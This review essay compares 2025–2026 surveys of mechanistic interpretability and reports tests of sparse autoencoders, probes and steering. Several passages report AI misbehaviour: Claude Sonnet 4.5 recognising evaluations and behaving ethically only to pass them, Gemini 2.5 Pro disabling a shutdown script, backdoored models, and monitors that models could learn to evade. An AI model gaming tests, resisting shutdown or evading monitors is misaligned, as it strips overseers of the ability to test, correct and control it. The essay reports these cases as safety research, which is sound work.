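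## Two 2026 surveys that ask what understanding is good for

The emoticon edit was a small test of whether understanding a model lets people do anything useful to it. Two surveys from 2026 address this question for mechanistic interpretability (MI) as a whole. One is a guide to changing models. The other is about safety and is much longer and more sceptical.

### Locate, steer, improve

Hengyuan Zhang, Zhihao Zhang and colleagues released *Locate, Steer, and Improve* in January 2026, and it appeared in the *Findings* of the ACL conference in July. They criticize existing reviews for mostly treating MI as an "observational science". They think some, including Ferrando and colleagues' primer, pursue understanding for its own sake. They say others, such as those by Bereska and Gavves and by Rai and colleagues, cover applications incompletely and often blur the difference between tools for diagnosing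 a model and tools for changing it.

Calling the earlier reviews "observational" is fairer as a complaint about purpose than about method, since they are full of interventions. Researchers who patch an activation usually want to learn what it does, and they discard the altered run afterwards. A reader of those reviews could find the name mover heads in GPT-2 and still have little idea what to do with them.

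The survey's first step is to locate the part responsible for a behaviour, which may be an attention head, a neuron, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature or something larger. The simplest way is to rank parts by how strongly they activate. For example, Lai and colleagues compared neurons' average activations on positive and negative text to find those tied to one style, which they could then switch off to rewrite text in the other. But a strongly active part may have no effect on the output, so Zhang and colleagues recommend such rankings only for a first pass, before any interventions.

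Steering means changing the part, for instance by scaling its activation, training only the selected weights or adding a vector to the residual stream. This can improve the model's alignment, capability or efficiency. For example, a layer that hardly changes the residual stream may be redundant, and the model might run faster without it.

One application, by Shi and colleagues (2024), goes through the whole sequence. It deals with conflicts between the prompt and what the model learned in training. Suppose the prompt contains an announcement that a company has a new chief executive, but the model still answers with the old name. Shi and colleagues scored feedforward neurons with integrated gradients. In the general form that Zhang and colleagues give, neuron $k$ gets the score

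$$\mathrm{IG}_k = (s_k-\tilde{s}_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial s_k}\big(\tilde{s}+\alpha(s-\tilde{s})\big)\,d\alpha$$

where $s$ is the list of the neurons' activations, $\tilde{s}$ is a baseline and $F$ is an output such as the logit for the new name. The formula averages the gradient while all the activations move from the baseline to their real values, then multiplies it by the distance neuron $k$ has moved. The scores add up to the total change in $F$.

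Shi and colleagues intersected the sets of top-scoring neurons, called the neurons in the intersection context-aware neurons, and reweighted them. To see why this can work, suppose these neurons raise the new name's logit by 2 relative to the old name's, while the rest of the model raises the old name's logit by 3 relative to the new name's. The old name then leads by 1. Doubling the neurons' contribution to 4 puts the new name ahead by 1.

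The reweighting also supplies the causal evidence that the gradients lacked, because a changed answer shows that the neurons matter, though they may also do other things. Following the prompt isn't always an improvement, since the same model would presumably be quicker to believe a false announcement. Locating a part accurately doesn't guarantee a better edit either, as Hase and colleagues found for stored facts. A developer might also get the same result by telling the model to trust the announcement. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* tags more than 200 papers by method and is most useful as a catalogue of things to try, but a developer still has to test whether a given method beats the simpler option.

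### What Barez and colleagues count as mechanistic

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, which Barez and colleagues published later in 2026, is mainly about that comparison. Its main text is 128 pages long. Its coauthors include Saphra and Stella Biderman, and Biderman also signed the open-problems paper by Sharkey and colleagues. Barez and colleagues call the link from mechanistic understanding to safer systems "largely untested", so for each method they ask what it lets people do and whether people could do it just as well without looking inside the model.

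They set two criteria for mechanistic work:

- **Engagement with internals:** it examines representations, components or weights, and doesn't stop at how outputs depend on inputs.
- **Causal claims:** it intervenes, for instance by patching or removing something, to show that one thing causes another.

This is close to Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow technical definition. A probe fails the second criterion until someone uses the direction it found to change the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues are not entirely consistent, however, because their formal definition a few pages later requires only the study of internal computations in relation to behaviour, and the probe would meet that definition.

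They also give a chapter to training data attribution, which by their own account meets neither criterion. These methods trace a model's behaviour back to its training examples. Some search the training text for passages that match the output word for word, while others use gradients to estimate how much each example influenced a prediction. Neither kind examines the computation in between. Barez and colleagues include them because researchers increasingly combine data attribution with interpretability methods. For example, a researcher who finds a feature that makes a model flatter its users might guess what sort of training text produced it, then use data attribution to check.

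Barez and colleagues cover causal abstraction only briefly, saying it needs a different theoretical framework, although they call it "arguably mechanistic". This is understandable in such a long survey, but it is a loss because they later recommend the technique for one of their hardest open problems.

### Five dimensions, tried on one circuit

MI researchers measure success in incompatible ways. They may score an SAE by its reconstruction error and a circuit by how much of the model's behaviour it recovers, and they often report only the examples that worked. Barez and colleagues propose judging all methods on the same five dimensions.

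| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the real effects of interventions? | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts explain? | Share of inputs on which changing them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds or rewordings |
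| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost when researchers remove them |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in people's accuracy at predicting the model |

Their protocol has five steps. Researchers fix the model, the behaviour and the criteria for success, then choose baselines. They run the method under several seeds and settings, score it on all five dimensions, and report the failures along with the successes.

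One example is the claim by Wang and colleagues that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small carry out indirect object identification (IOI), the task with Mary and John. Barez and colleagues don't score this claim, but we know enough about the circuit to try scoring it. Random sets of 26 heads would be a suitable baseline.

The claim does well on attribution faithfulness because Wang and colleagues measured the heads' importance by patching. Gradient-based estimates could be much less faithful, as attribution patching was on the feedforward blocks of GPT-2 Large. The claim is weaker on completeness because the circuit leaves out the feedforward blocks. Its stability is also doubtful, because Conmy and colleagues got a different-looking circuit when they included those blocks and merged the token positions.

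Causal validity is harder to score than it looks. The sufficiency score is the circuit's performance divided by the full model's:

$$\mathrm{Sufficiency} = \frac{\text{performance with only the circuit active}}{\text{performance of the full model}}$$

Suppose the full model favours "Mary" by a logit difference of 3. A circuit without the negative name mover heads, which lower the logit for "Mary", might reach 4. It would score 1.33, higher than a circuit that reproduced the model exactly, even though it describes the model less well. Self-repair makes the necessity score too low.

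The specificity score divides the effect on the chosen behaviour by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of control tasks. GPT-2 reuses some of the IOI heads for a task about the colours of objects. If removing the circuit lowered performance by 3 on IOI and by 2 on colours, specificity would be 3/5, or 0.6. Adding a second control task, on which performance fell by 1, would lower the score to 0.5 even though the circuit was the same. A low score may mean only that the model uses general-purpose parts.

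A test of human interpretability would have people predict the model's answers with and without a description of the circuit. Most English speakers would guess "Mary" either way, so the description would look useless. A fair test needs sentences for which the model gives surprising answers.

So there is good evidence that these heads matter, but poor evidence that they are the whole mechanism. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, so the second result isn't unusual. They set no passing score, and concede that any threshold may be arbitrary and that scoring all five dimensions may require too many resources in large studies.

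A more serious weakness is that the framework hardly tests what the survey is about. The closest measure is debugging utility, which is how much an explanation increases people's chance of fixing an error. But it compares having an explanation with having none, when the relevant alternative is often a better prompt. The protocol's suggested baselines are random directions, principal components, single neurons and probes, all of which involve looking inside the model.

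### Six orientations

Barez and colleagues also sort current research into six "orientations", meaning research programmes with their own goals and assumptions. The ratings in the table are theirs.

| Orientation | Aim | Scalability | Robustness to deception | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve safety problems with whatever works | High | Medium | Short |
| Ambitious | Understand the model's computation completely | Low | High | Long |
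| Developmental | Explain how abilities and structures form in training | Low | Unknown | Long |
| Across time | Predict training outcomes and intervene early | Medium | Unknown | Medium |
| Introspective | Get models to explain themselves | High | Low | Medium |
| Automated | Have software and AI agents do the analysis | Medium | Low | Short |

The orientations overlap. Developmental research and interpretability across time both study training, and differ mainly in whether the goal is to explain it or to control it. Introspective methods are convenient because anyone can ask a model a follow-up question in a chat window. But the model may invent a plausible story, give a different one when the question is worded differently, or mislead on purpose. Barez and colleagues therefore treat its answers as hypotheses to check with other methods. For example, if a model reports that it relied on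 certain information to reach an answer, changing that information inside the model should change the answer. They also warn that an automated pipeline can repeat the same error across every feature it labels, and suggest that people review a random sample of its explanations, perhaps 5%.

The ratings mix present performance with hopes. Ambitious interpretability gets a "high" for robustness to deception, but nobody has a complete account of a frontier model, so nobody has been able to test one on a deceptive model. The "high" is therefore a rating of the goal, while the "medium" for pragmatic research is a rating of tools people already use.

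### The pragmatists and the ambitious

The dispute between the first two orientations became public in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's MI team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. Years of ambitious work, including its own, had produced less than it hoped. Self-repair repeatedly confounded causal experiments, and dictionary methods left persistent errors. Models had also begun to do things worth studying directly, such as recognising tests. The team also takes seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is two to five years away, and wants work that produces results within about ten years.

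Its members now start from a "North Star", a goal that would help AGI go well, and choose a proxy task that lets them measure progress with today's models. They try the simplest methods first, which they call method minimalism. They still allow exploratory work, but they aim to get a good signal within two weeks and then look for a task that shows the insight is real.

Their main example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Anthropic's usual tests found that misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at noticing that it was being tested and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

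In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a terminal that was due to shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The DeepMind team read its written reasoning, without looking inside the model, and found that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. In a companion post, the team lists a "science of misalignment", meaning investigating why a model took a harmful action, among the ways interpretability could help.

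Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argued for ambitious interpretability the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares studying behaviour to debugging a program with print statements, which each reveal a little but together can give a misleading picture. A proper debugger exposes wrong assumptions the programmer hadn't noticed. He argues that understanding should also stay useful for longer, because future systems will probably look very different from current ones, and people who know why an alignment method works have a better chance of seeing when it is about to fail.

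Gao points to circuit sparsity, in which his team trains models whose circuits are small. The heads in the IOI circuit have over 1,500 channels in total, 64 per head. The new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained these models from scratch, and explaining an existing model could be much harder. Gao guesses that the method will extend to existing models, and would count an interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1 as a major step.

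Both sides want regular empirical feedback but disagree about what should count as progress. Gao would score the explanation itself, for instance by replacing a model's activations with ones simulated from the explanation and checking that the model still works. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so he proposes starting with weaker tests and tightening them. The DeepMind team thinks ambitious work should be justified by results on tasks, like any other method. The team had spent much of 2024 reducing SAEs' approximation error, and couldn't say what it had learned from lowering the error without eliminating it.

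The Sonnet case supports both sides. A crude method repaired an important test that had stopped working, without anyone first needing a deep understanding of the model. But the 8% figure may be too low, because the vector only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, or too high, if the intervention itself caused some of the bad behaviour. The DeepMind team acknowledges that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty. A better account of the mechanism would help.

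Commenters objected to both positions. One told the DeepMind team that important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use, and that Newton could hardly have predicted what mechanics would change. The team concedes that this might be true and wants part of the field to keep doing work without a planned use. Another commenter, responding to Gao's essay, argued that full understanding is impossible even for one question at a time, because a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could overturn the answer. The commenter added that if the aim is only to be more reliable than the pragmatists, it is unclear why anyone should call it ambitious. Gao acknowledges that the goal may be out of reach.

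The DeepMind team's position is stronger for the next safety test on a current model, but weaker as advice to the whole field, because a task built around today's models can't measure the value of knowledge that is useful mainly because it carries over to different models.

### Against methods that don't look inside

Alternatives to MI for safety work include filters on inputs and outputs, instructions in the prompt, and training. Barez and colleagues acknowledge the strengths of these methods, noting that prompting often controls behaviour better than changing a model's internals does. But filters and prompts leave the dangerous ability in place, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove the filter.

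Filtering the training data avoids this problem because the model never learns the material. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text on biological threats when training models with 6.9 billion parameters, and the models still resisted hostile fine-tuning after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of related text. But developers have to filter before they train, at considerable cost, and a model with a search tool may find the material anyway.

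Knowledge editing competes with retraining. ROME, an early method, uses patching to find the feedforward layer that stores an association and adds a rank-one matrix to its weights:

$$W \leftarrow W + uv^\top$$

The layer's output for an input $x$ changes by $u\,(v \cdot x)$. If $v \cdot x$ is 1 for the target fact, the output changes by $u$. It doesn't change for an unrelated input at right angles to $v$, but it changes by 40% of $u$ for an unrelated input where $v \cdot x$ is 0.4. This kind of overlap is one way an edit can cause side effects, which were substantial in early methods. Barez and colleagues report that newer methods have greatly reduced them. A related method, PISCES, uses SAE features to erase a whole concept from the weights. It reduced accuracy on the target concepts to near chance while preserving general ability.

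Steering is simpler and, for now, more effective than editing. A developer could use it to make a medical chatbot less likely to give in when a patient insists that fainting is just stress. The developer would average the difference in activations between examples of holding firm and examples of giving in, then add that vector to the model's activations as it writes. But such vectors often work less well on related tasks, so Barez and colleagues recommend steering as a complement to other measures. They also list prompting as a promising method for this use.

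Looking inside a model has the clearest advantage in monitoring, because a model may plan something that its output doesn't reveal. The backdoor probes are the best evidence so far. Barez and colleagues also describe a more elaborate, hypothetical monitor that would trace a circuit of SAE features for every token and stop the model if, say, features for explosives began to drive its answer. False alarms and models that learn to evade the monitor are unsolved problems. For auditing models before release, they put behavioural evaluation first and probes second. They also cite a finding that AI agents investigating other models did not clearly do better with current tools for reading activations than with behavioural tests.

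They conclude overall that MI should be one layer of defence among several. This is sensible, but they base it mostly on the known strengths and weaknesses of each approach. Few of the studies they describe test an internal method and a good behavioural one on the same safety problem, which is needed to answer their opening question.

### Risks and open problems

Bereska and Gavves had already warned of misuse, false confidence and wasted resources. Barez and colleagues add the risk that tools fail silently in deployment. For example, a steering vector can stop working without producing an error message.

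They consider false confidence the most insidious risk. In their example, a team examines 30% of a model's computation and reports that it found no circuit for deception. A short calculation shows how little this means. Suppose the team first thought there was a 50% chance of such a circuit, equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and that its search never misses. Finding nothing lowers the probability only to

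$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5} \approx 41\%$$

Barez and colleagues therefore want every report to state how much of the model it covered. They also argue that mechanistic analysis is needed to verify that a model lacks an ability, because behavioural tests can only confirm that it has one. This is right in principle, but the example weakens the argument, because a search that covers only part of the model's internals can't prove that an ability is absent either.

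Even careful work can be wrong. Stander and colleagues challenged the account Chughtai and colleagues gave of their group networks, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues found both accounts incomplete and proposed a framework that covers them. The work can also waste resources. Training the replacement layers for one circuit-tracing method on a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours, which developers might have used for safeguards that work sooner.

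Many of the open problems that Barez and colleagues list, such as the lack of benchmarks and the difficulty of applying methods to large models, also appear in the list by Sharkey and colleagues. But Barez and colleagues begin by asking whether anyone would still need mechanistic understanding if developers could guarantee safety another way. They think better training may gradually reduce the need, but they expect mechanistic interpretability to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss.

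Another problem is that a stand-in model may work differently from the network it represents. SAEs and similar tools build a simpler copy of part of a network for researchers to study. The copy can give the same output by a different method, so it may lack a mechanism that is present in the original. One suggested solution is to swap activations in both and check that the effects agree, as in causal abstraction.

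It is also unclear how much of the toolkit will still work when architectures change. In many current models, a router sends each token to a few of many small feedforward blocks, called experts. Patching an activation in an early layer can change which experts are picked in later layers, and the researcher then can't easily separate the effect of the patch from the effect of the new experts.

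## Where the documents agree and differ

The documents define mechanistic interpretability (MI) differently but explain largely the same methods. For example, two surveys coauthored by Ziyu Yao disagree about whether a simple probe counts as MI. Rai and colleagues include it because they count any work that describes a model's internals, while Barez and colleagues exclude it because they also require an intervention.

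### Definitions

The table compares seven documents. It omits *Locate, Steer, and Improve* because that paper is mainly a guide to changing models. Work "counts" only if the authors treat it as MI, not if they merely discuss it.

| Document | What MI is | What a feature is | Must the evidence be causal? | Do probes count? | Does input attribution count? | How it groups methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
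| Bereska and Gavves | Specifying a network's computation completely, with AI safety as the motive | A unit of representation that cannot be split into simpler independent factors | No, though finding causes is the aim | Partly, since concept-based researchers use them too | No | Causal nature, phase, locality, comprehensiveness |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Reverse-engineering networks into understandable algorithms, mainly through circuits | A property of the input that people can interpret | No | No, but the primer covers them | No, but the primer covers it | Localising behaviour or decoding information |
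| Rai and colleagues | Any work that describes a model's internals | A property of the input that people can interpret and the activations encode | No | Yes | No | Research task: features, circuits, universality |
| Mueller and colleagues | Understanding a model through its components or representations, ideally as a causal graph | They work with mediators instead | Not for the name, but for an explanation | Yes, as a source of candidate mediators | No | Type of mediator, then search method |
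| Saphra and Wiegreffe | Four definitions, two technical and two cultural | Outside their subject | Only under the narrow technical definition | Under the broad technical definition | Under the broad cultural definition | By definition and community |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Studying the mechanisms by which networks generalise | Nobody has a satisfactory formal definition | No, but descriptions need validation | Yes | Not as a way to explain single decisions | Reverse engineering or concept-based |
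| Barez and colleagues | Studying internals and testing causal claims by intervention | A unit of representation | Yes | Not until someone intervenes | No | Object of study, such as features, circuits or training |

Only Barez and colleagues make intervention a general condition. In practice, the surveys disagree less than this suggests, because all six that explain methods warn that a probe can find information the model doesn't use. They use different names for such a result but agree on what it proves.

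The documents disagree more deeply about what counts as a feature. Ferrando et al. and Rai et al. require that people can interpret it. Bereska and Gavves don't, partly because of adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network give a wrong answer. Some researchers think these changes affect patterns that the network uses but people can't interpret. Such a pattern can be a feature under Bereska and Gavves's definition, but under the narrower one, a complete list of a network's features would omit it even if the network depended on it. Ferrando et al. mention in a footnote that Chris Olah also wants to include properties people can't interpret, but they keep the narrower definition. They also treat "concept" as another word for a feature, while Bereska and Gavves reserve it for categories in the world.

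The documents also differ on what "circuit" means. Bereska and Gavves define a circuit as features and the weights that connect them. Strictly, this would exclude the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2, whose nodes are attention heads, but they still list it as progress in circuit analysis. Rai and colleagues explain that a circuit was originally defined as connections between features, and that later researchers extended the term to connections between components. They accept both definitions.

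### The methods they share

The next table covers the six surveys that explain methods. A method is central to a survey if it has a headed passage as one of the survey's own methods, or if the survey's main procedure depends on it. It is marginal if the survey discusses it briefly, reports only its findings or assigns it to another field. It is absent if it has no place in the survey's classification, even if the authors mention it in passing.

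| Method | Bereska and Gavves | Ferrando and colleagues | Rai and colleagues | Mueller and colleagues | Sharkey and colleagues | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Central | Central | Central | Central | Central | Central |
| Activation patching | Central | Central | Central | Central | Central | Central |
| Circuit discovery | Central | Central | Central | Central | Central | Central |
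| Sparse autoencoders | Central | Central | Central | Central | Central | Central |
| Logit lens | Central | Central | Central | Absent | Marginal | Central |
| Causal abstraction | Central | Central | Marginal | Central | Marginal | Marginal |
| Steering | Marginal | Central | Marginal | Marginal | Marginal | Central |
| Training dynamics | Marginal | Marginal | Marginal | Absent | Marginal | Central |

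Probes, activation patching, circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are central to all six documents. The logit lens is central to almost all of them, but it has no obvious place in a survey organised around mediators.

Some of these ratings are judgement calls, especially for training dynamics. Bereska and Gavves give the subject a section, where they describe the local learning coefficient, a measure of model complexity that researchers use to detect stages in training. But they also call training dynamics "primarily a distinct field". Rai and colleagues list it among findings, not techniques. Its low standing is odd, because Olsson and colleagues followed models through training to study induction heads, and their work is among the best known in MI.

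Documents that agree on a method may still use different names for it. Ferrando and colleagues note that other researchers call activation patching "causal mediation analysis", "causal tracing" or "interchange intervention". Rai and colleagues use "causal tracing" only for denoising, which puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. Many researchers call the reverse, noising, "ablation", but Ferrando and colleagues avoid that word because noising replaces the activation rather than removing it.

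In the text of their survey, Bereska and Gavves agree with Rai and colleagues that denoising reveals which components are sufficient, but the caption of the survey's figure on the subject states the reverse. A beginner who relied on the caption would draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment.

### A probe for truthfulness

Suppose a team runs a language model on 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements and records the activation at the end of each. They train a linear probe on these activations to tell true statements from false ones, and it classifies about 95% of new statements correctly. They don't change any activations to see how the model's behavior is affected.

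Rai and colleagues would count this as a finished MI study, because the team had a hypothesis about a chosen feature and tested the probe on new data. Sharkey and colleagues would also call it MI, specifically concept-based MI, but would treat the result as a hypothesis and ask for tests on statements about new topics. Mueller and colleagues would call it mechanistic but not causal, because the probe's direction is a candidate mediator whose indirect effect nobody has measured. They would also be careful about the intervention, since a change aimed at one property can alter another.

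Ferrando and colleagues would classify the study as decoding information, which falls outside what they call MI. Their main worry is that a probe can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. One control they cite, by Hewitt and Liang, is to retrain the probe on randomised labels. If it learns those about as well, its success on the real labels reflects the probe's own ability to learn more than it reflects information in the model.

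Bereska and Gavves treat truth probes as concept-based work that can complement MI, for instance by suggesting which directions to patch. They cite Farquhar and colleagues, who showed that arbitrary features can pass the test used in contrast-consistent search, which requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. For example, a probe could give every statement about France a probability of 1 and its negation 0, and do the reverse for all other statements. Each pair would add up to 1, but the probe would track topic rather than truth. The team in the example used labels, so it avoids this particular failure.

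They also infer from the linear representation hypothesis that a failure of the team's linear probe would have suggested that the model has no truth feature. If a more complicated probe then succeeded, the model would contain features from which truth can be computed, but would not represent truth itself. This reasoning depends on the hypothesis being true. A linear probe can also fail because researchers tested for the wrong property, as happened with the Othello model.

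The study counts as MI under Saphra and Wiegreffe's broad technical definition but not under their narrow one. Barez and colleagues would also exclude it, which is awkward because their own evidence includes linear probes that could predict when a backdoor would activate. By their criteria, a probe used only as a detector isn't mechanistic, though it may still be exactly what a developer needs.

If the team then subtracted the truth direction and the model began to give false answers, Barez and colleagues would accept the study as MI. Ferrando and colleagues would have no more reason to accept it than before, because the team still wouldn't have found a circuit. The study would also fall short of the complete specification that Bereska and Gavves aim for, since nobody would know how the model computes the direction or what later layers do with it.

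### How independent is the agreement?

Six surveys centre on the same four methods. Their agreement would be good evidence that these are the field's main methods if the six groups had chosen them independently. The first three surveys, by Bereska and Gavves, Ferrando and colleagues, and Rai and colleagues, came close to this. They first appeared between April and July 2024, share no authors, and each describe at least one of the others as concurrent work.

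However, the three reviews draw on the same papers. All three use the IOI study by Wang and colleagues to illustrate circuit analysis, and cover Conmy and colleagues' work on automating it. They cite nostalgebraist for the logit lens, and papers by Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues for SAEs. Rai and colleagues state that their three objects of study come from *Zoom In*. The reviews can therefore show which methods researchers were using and writing about in 2024, but their agreement adds little evidence that the methods are good.

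The same is true of some of the warnings. All six surveys cite Yonatan Belinkov on probes, and he coauthored one of them, the survey by Mueller and colleagues.

The later documents are even less independent. Sharkey and colleagues list the four 2024 surveys among earlier reviews. Barez and colleagues name three of those four among the surveys they build on, and cite Saphra and Wiegreffe on the field's confused terminology.

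Some of the same people also signed several documents:

| People | Documents they signed |
|---|---|
| David Bau and Eric Todd | Mueller and colleagues; Sharkey and colleagues |
| Mor Geva and Stella Biderman | Sharkey and colleagues; Barez and colleagues |
| Naomi Saphra | Saphra and Wiegreffe; Barez and colleagues |
| Ziyu Yao | Rai and colleagues; Barez and colleagues |

Shared authors link five of the seven documents, all except those by Bereska and Gavves and by Ferrando and colleagues, but the overlap is small. Only four of the 27 people who co-authored the survey by Barez and colleagues had co-authored one of the others, and two of those four, Geva and Biderman, were senior advisors. Sharing authors also did not guarantee a shared definition of MI. Geva, Biderman and Yao each co-authored one document that includes plain probes in MI and another that excludes them. Having read the same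 work probably explains more of the agreement than having authors in common.

### Two later surveys

If the list of methods spread mainly through reading, later surveys by other people should repeat it. A 2025 survey by Shu and colleagues is a poor test of this because it deals only with SAEs. According to Barez and colleagues, it covers SAE architectures, feature explanation, evaluation and applications. The existence of a separate survey on SAEs suggests how large the literature on them had become.

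The general overview in Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) is a better test. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka work at Wrocław University of Science and Technology and did not write any of the earlier documents, though they cite Bereska and Gavves, Rai and colleagues, Saphra and Wiegreffe, and Sharkey and colleagues. By the coding rule above, the four shared methods and the logit lens are central to their overview, causal abstraction and steering are marginal, and training dynamics is absent.

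Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's new definition of MI, studying a network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms", uses almost the same words as Rai and colleagues' earlier description of the field's goal. Their overview also combines three earlier definitions of a feature: the fundamental unit of representation, an interpretable property, and a direction in activation space. These definitions don't always apply to the same things. For example, the circular representation of the days of the week is interpretable but isn't a single direction.

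Some claims changed when later papers repeated them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call MI a "top-down approach", whereas Bereska and Gavves and Rai and colleagues call it bottom-up. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also cite Saphra and Wiegreffe when they write that the MI and natural language processing communities shared the goal of AI safety, but Saphra and Wiegreffe described it as the motive of many people on the MI side. Finally, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka doubt "structural" probes because these are self-supervised, but structural probes, which recover the grammatical tree of a sentence, learn from labelled trees. They probably confused these with what Bereska and Gavves call "structured" probes, such as contrast-consistent search, which are self-supervised.

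Rai and colleagues' formula for the logit lens normalises the activation before multiplying it by the output matrix. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cite them for the formula but leave out the normalisation, which can change which token ranks first. Suppose an activation is (2, 1), and the output matrix takes the logit for "Paris" from the first number and the logit for "Rome" from the second. Without normalisation, Paris leads by 2 to 1. A common form of normalisation divides the activation by its root mean square, here 1.58, and then multiplies each number by a learned scale. If the scales are 1 and 3, the logits are 1.26 for Paris and 1.90 for Rome. The shorter formula is reliable only if the output matrix already includes the scales.

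Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also searched publication databases, which could have given them a list of methods independent of earlier reviews. But a Web of Science search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned only 23 publications for 2024, compared with 1,963 for "explainable artificial intelligence". They point out that many relevant papers don't use the term and that the databases omit the blogs and forums where much MI research appeared. Their table of milestones has 11 entries, all from 2020 to 2023, and most are papers that the 2024 reviews had already covered.

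## How the shared methods have performed in later tests

Surveys can agree on a method that doesn't work well. Since 2025, researchers have compared several of the shared methods with simpler alternatives, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have done worst. A bad result may count against one use of a method or against the method itself. If a linear probe detects harmful requests better than an SAE does, the probe is the better choice for that task, but SAEs may still be useful for others. If an SAE can't find features that researchers built into the data, the method isn't doing what it was designed to do.

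### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported an attempt to use SAEs for a practical task: detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat model Gemma 2 9B IT, including prompts unlike those in the training data. They expected SAEs to have an advantage because a probe that uses only a few interpretable latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one that uses the whole activation.

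They trained on 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from Alpaca, and tested on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which is text added to get around a model's safety training. The test set used jailbreaks that were not in the training set. The team also wrote harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as one that only asked the model to repeat a dangerous request in capitals.

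An ordinary linear probe on layer 20 had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, meaning that a random harmful prompt had a 99.9% chance of ranking above a random harmless one. A probe on a single SAE latent did much worse and could not fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

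The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. These scored about 0.001 lower than probes on the original activations on the training data, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts. The SAEs had therefore discarded information that the detector needed, which is evidence against the SAEs themselves, or at least the ones the team trained.

The failure of the sparse probes is harder to interpret. Perhaps "harmful intent" isn't a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. If so, even a perfect SAE would do badly. For example, a latent for weapons would fire both on a request to build a weapon and on a request to put the words "build a weapon" in capitals. The right latents may also be missing, or the dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as it represents the real signal. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these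 causes.

One task and one model are limited evidence, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found similar results on many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* According to Smith and colleagues, the SAE probes in that paper rarely performed best, and had an advantage only when many labels were wrong or perhaps when there were few examples. Adding SAE probes to a set of other methods didn't reliably help. In a third study, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse when the team used each latent's highest value in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this technique did not consistently beat probes that learn which tokens to attend to.

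### Steering, and a partial rebuttal

SAEs also did badly at steering. They did worse than simple baselines on *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this was partly unfair. To steer with an SAE, someone must choose the latent that represents the concept, and a wrong label makes a good latent look useless. When they selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure, SAEs came close to LoRA, the fine-tuning method used as the reference. They also found, contrary to an earlier study, that very sparse dictionaries may not be necessary for this.

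So the dictionaries did contain directions that work for steering, and the earlier failure was largely due to how directions were chosen. But the supervised procedure needs examples of the concept, and a developer who has those could use them to train a steering method directly. The rebuttal therefore supports the claim that SAEs contain usable directions more than it supports using SAEs to steer.

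### Do SAEs find the right features?

Poor results on a task don't show whether an SAE has found the features that a network uses. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data made from known features. In the conference version, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained around 71% of the variation in the data.

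This is evidence against SAEs, because they are meant to recover hidden features. It also undermines reconstruction error as a measure of success. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations than from synthetic ones, so the 7–9% can't be treated as an estimate for language models.

Stability is another check that doesn't require knowing the network's true features. Researchers can train two SAEs on the same activations, starting from different random numbers, and see whether they learn the same dictionary. If the dictionaries differ, they can't both be the network's one true list of features. Barez and colleagues include this instability among the known failure modes of SAEs. It is a bigger problem for someone who wants to find the network's basic units than for someone who wants a few latents that are good enough to monitor. Passing the test is also only weak evidence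 that the features are right, since two runs could agree on the same wrong ones.

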